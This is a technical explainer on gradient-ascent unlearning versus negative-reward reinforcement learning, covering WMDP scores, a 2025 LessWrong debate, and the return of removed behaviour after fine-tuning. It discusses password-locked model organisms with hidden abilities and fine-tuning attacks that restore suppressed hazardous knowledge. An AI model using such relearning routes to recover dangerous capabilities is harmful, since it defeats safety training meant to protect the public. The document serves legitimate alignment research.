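# Gradient-ascent unlearning, negative reward, and the return of removed behaviour

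## Two ways to train a model to do less of something

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose something it learned earlier, such as a private person's address, the steps of a cyberattack, or a habit of flattering the user. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress specific types of knowledge". Forgetting and suppressing are different outcomes, since a model may stop producing something that its weights still hold.

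The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent (GA), which trains the model to assign a lower probability to examples of the unwanted text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, and if a scoring procedure gives that answer a low score, the training step makes it less likely. Both methods use negative updates, which are training steps that lower the probability of a given output. With both, the unwanted behaviour can return after further training, even on unrelated material.

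### Probabilities, losses and steps

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over many thousands of other tokens. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

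$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens of the answer before token $t$. A product of several hundred small numbers is awkward to handle, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4 and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.223 = −0.916.

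The cross-entropy loss is this log-probability with the sign reversed, usually averaged over the tokens. It is small when the model already finds the text likely and large when it does not: a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An ordinary training step moves every weight a little way against its entry in the list:

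$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. Repeating this update on a piece of text makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent changes the minus sign to a plus, which makes the text less likely.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the ordinary step to a fixed collection of prompts with prepared answers. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to sound like its staff can fine-tune it on a thousand good replies from its own files. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, and each gets a numerical score called a reward. The training procedure compares this reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of answers that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it. A "negative reward" in this sense is any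 reward below the baseline, even a positive number such as 3 out of 10 when the average is 6.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly describes fine-tuning as reproducing correct answers from a prepared dataset, and reinforcement learning as feedback on the model's own answers. Developers commonly use both in turn. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps: developers fine-tune the model on a dataset, train a second model to stand in for human judgement, and then optimise the first model against the second model's scores. The procedure usually treats the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, so the low reward for a bad answer applies to every token in it.

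### The data and the target

Training data are on-policy if the current model has just sampled them, and off-policy if they come from an earlier version of the model or from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning typically uses the model's own fresh answers, while unlearning typically uses a fixed file of text, most of which the model might never have written.

Unlearning researchers call this file the forget set, and they pair it with a retain set of examples on which performance must stay where it was. If a clinic wants its chatbot to lose one patient's address, the sentences that contain the address make up the forget set, and ordinary medical text can serve as the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the usual combination of the two as a single loss:

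$$L_{GD} = -L_{forget} + \alpha \, L_{retain}$$

This method, called gradient difference, performs gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain-set loss. At $\alpha = 0$ it reduces to plain gradient ascent.

A developer may want to remove either knowledge or a tendency from a model. For example, a model may know what a blackmail letter looks like without being inclined to send one. Most work on unlearning has dealt with knowledge. Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, say they are mainly interested in tendencies such as deceptiveness, sycophancy, cruelty and a propensity for extortion. They expect tendencies to be harder to remove than facts because tendencies are harder to separate from a model's general abilities.

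Removing a fault is easier to study when researchers know exactly what the fault is, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular fault. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. A team might train a chatbot to recommend a certain brand of coffee whenever breakfast comes up, then try to train the habit out and count how often the brand still appears. A more technical example is the password-locked model, which is trained to show some ability only when the prompt contains a password. The ability is clearly still in the weights even when the prompt has no password.

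### WMDP and MMLU

Two multiple-choice tests supply many of the numbers in this field. One measures what a model should lose, the other what it should keep.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone develop biological, cyber or chemical weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe 4,157 four-option questions written by academics and technical consultants. Later papers use a smaller set. *ICCU* (2026) and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) both report 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A program takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25%.

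The benchmark is called a "proxy" because its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. The consortium wrote them this way because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. They read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but they do not think a high score alone makes a model dangerous, because building a weapon also takes the ability to combine that knowledge.

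MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the older and broader test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, mostly of the kind found in practice exams. One question is how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. Random guessing would again score 25%. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%. Unlearning researchers don't try to lower the MMLU score, so a fall in it is a sign that unlearning has damaged abilities it was meant to leave intact.

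In an early test, Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method, which shifts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is close to chance, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU, a rival method, reduced biology accuracy only to 59.5% and lowered MMLU by 13 points. But MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. Under Li and colleagues' method, accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance.

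Recent open models start with much higher WMDP scores than Zephyr-7B did, so there is now more to unlearn. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 86.4% on WMDP biology and 76.5% on WMDP chemistry for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Both tests measure only outputs. A WMDP score that falls to 25% shows suppression, meaning that the knowledge no longer appears in the model's answers. Training may have removed the information, so that the model would have to learn it again, or it may only have disabled it, leaving most of what the model learned in the weights. Li and colleagues note that question answering cannot distinguish between these. The most direct way to find out is a relearning test, which involves fine-tuning the model again and measuring how quickly and how fully the knowledge returns.

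### The 2025 exchange

The comments under *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post published on the forum LessWrong on 27 June 2025, discussed together three questions that researchers can also study separately. The post reported on eight months of small experiments, in which almost every unlearning method raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning almost always restored the forgotten material immediately. It concluded that the methods had hidden the unwanted capabilities rather than removed them.

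Most of the thread is an argument between Filip Sondej, the post's first author, and one critic, who is almost certainly Fabien Roger. Sondej refers in a reply to "your paper with Aghyad Deeb", and Roger is Deeb's only co-author on the paper about whether unlearning removes information. Sondej says he will adopt that paper's test.

Roger asked what unlearning a tendency is meant to achieve. If the goal is a model that never tries anything evil, that concerns its behaviour rather than information in its weights, and he asked why ordinary RLHF or refusal training would not be enough. If the goal is a model that cannot easily relearn evil conduct, he wanted to know what information the training was supposed to remove, and he was not sure what the forget set would be. Sondej answered that suppression would be enough if it were robust, but that later changes to a model are likely to disrupt its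 refusal mechanism. For tendencies, he was aiming for removal from the weights, which he grouped with resistance to fine-tuning attacks that take little compute. He ranked this above suppression and below resistance to every possible attack.

Roger next objected that anyone who can recognise the evil behaviour well enough to unlearn it could simply have given it a negative reward. Sondej replied that simple unlearning methods are "pretty similar to applying negative rewards". He suggested, ending with "right?", that gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss is exactly the same thing without meta-learning, which repeatedly brings the unwanted ability back during training so that the unlearning can continue. Roger called this a good point and described gradient difference as roughly equal to reinforcement learning. He therefore thought reinforcement learning was the obvious way to present the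 algorithm, and "unlearning" a very misleading name for training a model "to do less X". Sondej accepted that the name might mislead.

The second question is why suppressed behaviour returns. Roger had pointed out that if developers train a model against evil behaviour early on, "random stuff" in later training may erode the effect. Erosion is the loss of a trained effect through later training on data that neither show nor correct the behaviour. It also affects behaviour added deliberately. Roger remarked that model organisms, which are trained to have a fault, often lose it after training on unrelated material, and he wanted "anti-erosion training" methods to make behaviour last. Sondej conjectured that erosion is a symptom of bad behaviour that training has only disabled. If training had truly removed the behaviour, he argued, it would be very unlikely to reappear by accident. He therefore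 expected the cure for erosion to resemble the defences against deliberate fine-tuning attacks, but he had so far run only the attacks and had not yet tried fine-tuning on unrelated data.

The third question is how selective an update is, meaning how far it changes only what is specific to its target. An update can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact, but also by weakening the model's understanding of "capital" or its expectation of a noun after "is". When Sondej and colleagues made a model unlearn the French capital, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. They suspect that something similar happens with hazardous biology, where the update may damage many harmless concepts on which the dangerous facts depend. Retraining on unrelated biology would then repair those concepts and restore the dangerous facts too.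 They therefore restrict the update in advance so that it does not disturb what the model shares between good and bad uses, instead of repairing the damage afterwards with a retain set. Sondej expected such improvements to carry over to reinforcement learning because he considered the two kinds of update similar, and he ended the post by restating its thesis to cover both: "unlearning and negative RL updates need to be more selective".

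## When gradient ascent and negative reward give the same update

Sondej suggests that gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss is exactly the same as negative reward. A short calculation shows that this is true for an answer the model has just written, but not for the fixed forget sets used in most unlearning work. With fixed sets, the two updates differ most when the unwanted behaviour has almost gone.

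### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of the model's own answers. For a single prompt, which the notation here leaves out, this average is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

The reward $r(y)$ does not depend on the weights, so the gradient of $J$ is $\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$. No computer can add up all possible answers, but the derivative of a logarithm offers a way round. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, each $\nabla \pi(y)$ equals $\pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$, and therefore

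$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers drawn from the model. A training program can estimate it by sampling a few answers, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and averaging the results. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Davis and Recht (2025) give the same derivation in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and point out that $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is also the gradient used in supervised learning. Most reinforcement learning of language models therefore looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs.

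Suppose now that a scorer gives −1 to every answer in some unwanted set $U$ and 0 to everything else. Only the unwanted answers are left in the sum:

$$\nabla J = -\sum_{y \in U} \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = -\nabla \pi_\theta(U)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(U)$ is the total probability that the model writes something unwanted, and on average the training lowers exactly that. When the program samples one particular unwanted answer $y$, the step it takes is

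$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \theta + \eta\, \nabla L(y)$$

because the cross-entropy loss $L(y)$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$. This is the gradient-ascent step on that answer. (If the loss is an average over tokens, the step is shorter but points the same way.) An acceptable answer has reward 0 and changes nothing. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training models for reasoning and for search advertising, writes the objective for incorrect answers in just this form, as −1 times the log-probability of each incorrect answer in the sample.

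The two updates are equal only when the answers are fresh samples from the current model and the training program subtracts no baseline from the rewards, does not clip the update, and adds no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Reinforcement learning in practice usually breaks at least one of these conditions, and unlearning usually does not use fresh samples.

### A model with three possible answers

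A small example shows how much the freshness of the samples matters. For each token, a language model first computes a number called a logit, $z$, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one token's logit raises that token's probability and lowers the probability of every other token. The derivative of $\log \pi_1$ is $1 - \pi_1$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-\pi_j$ with respect to each other logit $z_j$.

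Suppose a model has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first answer is unwanted, and the weights are the logits themselves. (In a real model, many tokens share the same weights, so a step on one answer also moves the logits of others in ways this example leaves out.) A gradient-ascent step of size 1 on the first answer changes the logits by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, which makes the new probabilities about 0.594, 0.280 and 0.127. The other two answers gain the probability that the first one lost, and the likelier of them gains more. The second answer goes from twice as likely as the third to about 2.2 times as likely.

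Gradient ascent on a fixed forget set takes this step every time it reaches the example. Reinforcement learning takes it only when the model samples the unwanted answer, which happens 70% of the time. The other 30% of samples have reward 0, so the average change is 0.7 times as large: −0.21, +0.14 and +0.07.

At a probability of 0.7 the methods are still close, but they separate as training succeeds. If $p$ is the probability of the unwanted answer, gradient ascent on fixed data changes its logit by $-(1-p)$, and reinforcement learning changes it on average by $-p(1-p)$:

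| Probability of the unwanted answer | Change in its logit, gradient ascent on fixed data | Average change in its logit, reward −1 on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.7 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| 0.3 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |

Reinforcement learning's update shrinks towards zero as the behaviour disappears, because there is hardly anything left to penalise. The update from gradient ascent on fixed data keeps growing, and at a probability of 0.01 it is a hundred times as strong as reinforcement learning's. Reinforcement learning lowers $\pi$, which cannot go below zero, while gradient ascent lowers $\log \pi$, which has no lower limit. This is one reason why long runs of gradient ascent can ruin a model.

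Gradient ascent and negative reward both start slowly when the model is nearly certain of the unwanted answer. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) counts this as a fault of gradient ascent, along with the strong push at low probabilities, because the updates are smallest when the most unlearning remains to be done and grow largest once the text is already gone.

### Fixed text and fresh samples

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the usual rationale for unlearning on fixed text. The original model trained on both the forget set and the retain set, so raising the loss on the forget set should roughly undo its share of the training. The aim is to get close to a model that never saw those texts, regardless of how often the current model would write them.

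Reinforcement learning can also use old or borrowed answers, but it then needs a correction. If the answers come from some other distribution $\mu$, such as an earlier version of the model, the correct average is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]$$

The ratio $\pi/\mu$, called the importance weight, makes an old answer count for less if the current model has become less likely to write it. If an unwanted answer had a probability of 0.7 when it was stored and has a probability of 0.01 when it is reused, its importance weight is about 0.014. Gradient ascent gives the same answer a weight of 1, however much the model has changed.

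*Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to unlearning. Its method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse questions about the material it should forget. The method stores groups of answers with low average rewards and trains on them again later, weighting each answer by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. It clips this ratio so that no stored answer can dominate the update.

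Other work has brought gradient ascent closer to the on-policy update without sampling. If the forget set always gives the same answer to a prompt, then $\mu = 1$ for that answer and the importance weight is its current probability. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) describes a weighted gradient ascent that multiplies the update on each token by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. At $\alpha = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent. At $\alpha = 1$ it has the same factor of $p$ as the right-hand column of the table, but applied to each token separately. The paper argues for fairly small values of $\alpha$, because they keep more of the unlearning power and large ones can end the unlearning too early. A fully on-policy weight may therefore be too weak if the goal is to remove a text rather than stop the model from reciting it.

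The effect is much stronger for long texts. A model that gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.9 has memorised the passage well, but it will reproduce it word for word only about once in 37,000 attempts, since $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.000027. A reward of −1 for reciting the passage would almost never apply, while gradient ascent can train on the passage immediately.

A forget set and a scorer also target different outputs. If the unwanted behaviour is blackmail, a forget set might contain 500 threatening letters, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of those letters. It may also lower the probability of letters with different wording, depending on how the model generalises. A scorer can penalise any threat it detects, including one that nobody thought to put in the forget set, but only if the model writes it during training. If the model makes a threat once in 10,000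 answers, the developer has to sample about 10,000 answers for each negative update.

### Baselines, groups and clipping

A common intuition is that more punishment means a stronger negative update. But if every answer gets −1, good or bad, the expected gradient is zero:

$$-\sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = -\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = -\nabla 1 = 0$$

In the three-answer example, penalising the first answer lowers its logit by 0.3, and penalising either of the others raises the first answer's logit by 0.7. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these changes are −0.21, +0.14 and +0.07, which add up to zero. A penalty can only move probability from some answers to others, so it has no average effect unless some answers go unpenalised.

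For the same reason, subtracting a baseline from every reward does not change the average update when the samples are fresh. If the baseline in the example is the average reward, −0.7, the unwanted answer gets −0.3 and the others get +0.7, and the first logit still changes by −0.21 on average. Any single step differs from gradient ascent, though, because the program also trains on the acceptable answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general weights for rewards of 1 and 0 with the group average as the baseline. If a share $q$ of the answers succeeds, each success gets $1 - q$ and each failure gets $-q$. Davis and Recht show that only the gap between the rewards for good and bad answers affects the average update, so rewarding good answers with 0 and bad ones with −1 gives the same average update as rewarding them with 1 and 0.

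This does not hold for old data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) show that lowering the baseline on old data amounts to adding supervised training on the old answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that the choice of baseline is critical to performance when the data are off-policy. Plain gradient ascent is an extreme case because it gives everything in the forget set a reward of −1. This constant reward would have no effect on average if the samples were fresh and unfiltered. It has an effect only because the forget set differs from what the model would write.

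Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates for each an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the answers in a group fail, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Know What You Know* that implementations then set all the advantages to zero, so the group gives no signal. This matters for strong habits, because if a model behaves badly 99% of the time and the program samples eight answers per prompt, about 92% of the groups contain only bad answers. Zhao and colleagues instead give each answer in such a group an advantage of −1, then scale it by the model's confidence. This is consistent with the result that a uniform penalty averages to zero, because only groups of failures get this penalty. The penalty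 moves probability towards acceptable answers that the model could have written but did not.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how fast the update shrinks as the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer. In the idealised version of GRPO that Davis and Recht analyse, which uses exact averages instead of small groups, the unwanted logit changes by $-\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour. This is about −0.46 at $p = 0.7$ and −0.10 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, the change is about ten times as large as under plain REINFORCE and a tenth as large as under gradient ascent on fixed data.

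Gradient ascent on a forget set always pushes down the probability of the text in that set, but comparing answers within a group can reward bad behaviour. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt contain threats and a judge scores them from 1 to 3 out of 10. If the average is 2, training makes the threats that scored 3 more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that when a reward model supplies the scores, the sign of an answer's reward can depend on the rest of the batch.

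Clipping limits how far the probabilities can move before the program samples new answers. GRPO and its predecessor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) compute the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. For a token with a negative advantage, clipping removes the gradient once this ratio falls below a limit. Zhu and colleagues set the limit at 0.8, so a token that starts at 0.5 gets no gradient below 0.4 until the program samples again. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and a token with an advantage of −1 gets the same update as in gradient ascent. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts and then updated the model in several smaller batches, so the two updates were strictly equal only for the first batch after each sampling.

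### Training on penalties alone

The same paper tests what happens when a model learns only from its failures. Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems from a dataset called MATH, with a program to check the final answers. In one version, which they call negative sample reinforcement, they trained only on wrong answers, with a reward of −1. In another, positive sample reinforcement, they trained only on correct ones, with a reward of +1. They also ran ordinary PPO and GRPO. For each trained model they measured the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, for various values of $k$. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

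| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

With penalties alone, the model gained 12.5 points on MATH at one attempt, almost as much as with PPO, and lost nothing at 256 attempts. The model trained only on correct answers lost 5.7 points at 256 attempts because its answers had become less varied. AIME, a competition for school students, has only 30 problems a year, so the differences on it at 256 attempts amount to one to three problems. On Qwen3-4B, penalties alone raised the accuracy of direct answers on MATH to 94.0% at one attempt, close to the 94.5% the model reaches in its slower "thinking"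 mode. Training on correct answers alone did not improve that model.

To explain this, Zhu and colleagues calculate how a penalty changes the logits. The penalised token's logit falls in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is that token's probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's probability. They conclude that a penalty hardly affects tokens with probability close to 1, such as ordinary grammar in a wrong solution, that the lost probability goes to alternatives that were already fairly likely, and that the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

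Zhu and colleagues' formula has an extra factor of $\pi$ because they differentiate the probability rather than its logarithm. For a token that the model has already sampled, the REINFORCE step is proportional to $1 - \pi$, and the extra factor reflects only how often the model samples the token. Separating the two factors doesn't change their conclusions, but it makes penalties easier to compare with gradient ascent. Yang derives the same $1 - p$ for gradient ascent on fixed text, so gradient ascent also barely changes near-certain tokens and moves probability towards plausible alternatives. Zhu and colleagues see the small update at high confidence as protection for what the model knows, while Yang sees it as a failure to unlearn. Only the third benefit, that the updates stop by themselves, depends on fresh samples.

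The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. By Zhu and colleagues' definitions, the objectives for training on correct answers and on wrong answers differ only by a constant, and with unlimited fresh samples both should give the same average update. The large differences in the table must therefore come from the details of the training, and one likely cause is the small number of samples. Rewarding one correct solution takes probability from everything else, including other correct solutions that the model did not write. These losses would cancel out over many samples, but they may not with eight answers per prompt, several updates per batch and clipping.

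Penalties also account for much of the update in ordinary reinforcement learning. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) splits the gradient into one part from answers with positive advantages and another from answers with negative advantages. The two parts were similar in size, but the negative part was closer in direction to the full update, at an average angle of 28.0 degrees compared with 40.5 for the positive part.

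A model can get better at mathematics by training on negative updates alone, which is encouraging for unlearning. But the evidence comes mainly from Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall noticeably when they continued for hundreds of steps. Mathematics is also easier than unlearning in an important respect, because when a model stops giving a wrong answer, the next most plausible answer has a fair chance of being correct. If a model is trained to stop making one kind of threat, its next most plausible output might be another threat, which a scorer would also have to catch.

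### Retain sets, rewards and KL penalties

Gradient ascent rarely runs on its own. Gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on a retain set, takes this step on a forget example $y_f$ and a retain example $y_r$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \left[ -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_f) + \alpha\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r) \right]$$

This update is REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for the forget example and $+\alpha$ for the retain example, applied to fixed data without importance weights. Zhu and colleagues propose almost the same combination for the model's own answers, with −1 for each wrong answer and $+\lambda$ for each correct one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained model scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256. Performance declined in long runs when they trained on penalties alone, but not with this combination. They suggest that some positive training may be necessary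 for stability, and unlearning researchers add a retain set for the same reason. Roger's remark that gradient difference is roughly reinforcement learning is therefore right about the form of the update.

The match is less close in what the positive examples are for. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the correct answers respond to the same prompts as the wrong ones and show the model what to do instead. A retain set usually consists of other text and only protects the rest of the model. In reinforcement learning that is typically the job of a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and it is zero if they are identical:

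$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) shows that the gradient of a KL penalty has the same form as the policy gradient, so the penalty acts like an extra reward of $-\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{ref})$ on each token. This reward is positive for tokens that the model has become less likely to choose than the reference model, and negative for those it has become more likely to choose.

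This can work against unlearning. In the three-answer example, the unwanted answer falls from 0.7 to 0.594 after one step. If the original model is the reference, the KL penalty now gives the unwanted answer a reward of about +0.16 and the other two −0.34 and −0.24, before any scaling. In GRPO, according to the formula that Yang quotes, the total weight on a token is

$$A + \beta \left( \frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 \right)$$

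where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With an advantage of −1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the value that Zhu and colleagues use for GRPO, the two terms balance when the token is about a thousand times less likely than under the reference model. Below that point, the update starts to bring the token back. Gradient ascent without a KL term has no such floor.

Developers can avoid the conflict by applying the KL penalty only to retain examples or by choosing a different reference model. Pang and colleagues' method, RULE, uses a different reference model. It first fine-tunes the model to refuse questions about the forget material, then uses this refusing model as the reference during reinforcement learning. RULE rewards refusals on the forget questions and normal answers on questions about similar subjects, so unlike plain gradient ascent, it also trains the model in what to do instead.

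Retain training and KL penalties have different effects when added to gradient ascent. Pang and colleagues compare them using Llama 3 8B Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark that asks models to forget real celebrities. The original model scored 76.9 on questions about the celebrities to be forgotten and 87.6 on questions about neighbouring subjects. Plain gradient ascent lowered these scores to 68.4 and 79.8. With a retain term, they were 68.8 and 81.4, so the model kept slightly more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. With a KL term, they were 66.1 and 75.5, so the model forgot a little more about the celebrities but also lost more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

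### How far "exactly the same" holds

Sondej named two conditions for the updates to be the same, a cross-entropy loss and no meta-learning, but the examples must also come from the current model. If a developer samples answers at every step and performs gradient ascent on the threats among them, each update is identical to REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for threats. If the developer instead uses a file of threats from last month, each step still points in the direction that a negative reward would give for that text, but its weight is wrong, and the error grows as the threats become rarer. Sondej's phrase just before, "pretty similar", describes the usual case better.

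Improvements in unlearning can carry over to negative rewards if both updates use the same gradient, even if they weight it differently. For example, the masking rule that Sondej and colleagues propose lets a parameter change only if its unlearning gradient and retain gradient have the same sign. A developer could compute that mask just as well for an answer that the model has just written. The mask might help less there, however, because reinforcement learning already makes smaller updates as the behaviour becomes rare, and so may do less damage for the mask to prevent.

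Roger's case for simply using negative rewards holds for behaviour that appears often enough to sample. It is much weaker for knowledge the model has but rarely writes out, and for tendencies that appear once in many thousands of answers. In these cases, a developer with a suitable forget set can make negative updates that a reward would almost never trigger.

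## What repeated negative updates do to a model

A single gradient-ascent step barely changes a model, but unlearning repeats the step over the whole forget set, usually for several passes. *Negative Preference Optimization* calls the result catastrophic collapse and gives an example. After gradient ascent on a set of invented biographies, Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, answered a question about the first US president by repeating "narr" over and over. When gradient ascent was combined with ordinary training on a retain set, the model named George Washington but then continued with "narrated by narrative narrator".

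### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

Ordinary training slows down by itself because the cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero and its gradient shrinks as the target token's probability approaches one. Gradient ascent does not slow down this way, because the loss has no upper limit. The loss on a token is 13.8 at a probability of one in a million and 27.6 at one in a trillion, and the gradient on the token's logit is close to its maximum size at both.

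The *RIFT* paper (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers, describes this as a gradient explosion. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $\pi$ is $1/\pi$, which grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches zero. But a probability near zero hardly responds to changes in its own logit, so the steps on the logits stay roughly constant in size. The harm builds up because these steps never get smaller.

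The model with three possible answers shows this if the third and least likely answer is now the unwanted one. With gradient-ascent steps of size 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Steps | First answer | Second answer | Third answer (unwanted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.080 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.036 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |

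In the later rows, each step divides the probability of the unwanted answer by about seven, and further steps would keep doing so indefinitely. A real model computes its logits from weights it also uses for everything else, so these steps keep changing the rest of the model long after it has stopped producing the unwanted text.

### The squeezing effect

The second answer in the table falls from 0.2 to 0.006, although the updates did not penalise it. The first answer gains almost all the probability that the second answer and the unwanted one lose. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They show that a negative update on one output always raises the probability of the most likely remaining output, while outputs that were already unlikely tend to become less likely.

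The softmax gradient gives the exact condition. If $u$ is the penalised answer and $j$ is any other, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $j$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi_j \approx \eta \left( \pi_j + \pi_u - \sum_k \pi_k^2 \right)$$

The sum of squares is close to 1 when the model is confident and close to 0 when it spreads its probability widely. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and the developer penalises another that has 0.001. The sum is then at least 0.81, and no other token has more than 0.099, so every token except the most likely one loses probability. If the developer instead penalises the most likely token, $\pi_u$ is 0.9 and the sum is at most 0.82, so all the other tokens gain probability.

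Gradient ascent on memorised text at first takes probability from the memorised words and spreads it over the alternatives. Once those words have become unlikely, further steps on the same text move probability from most of the alternatives to the most likely one. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples seldom has this second effect, because the model rarely generates an answer that has become unlikely.

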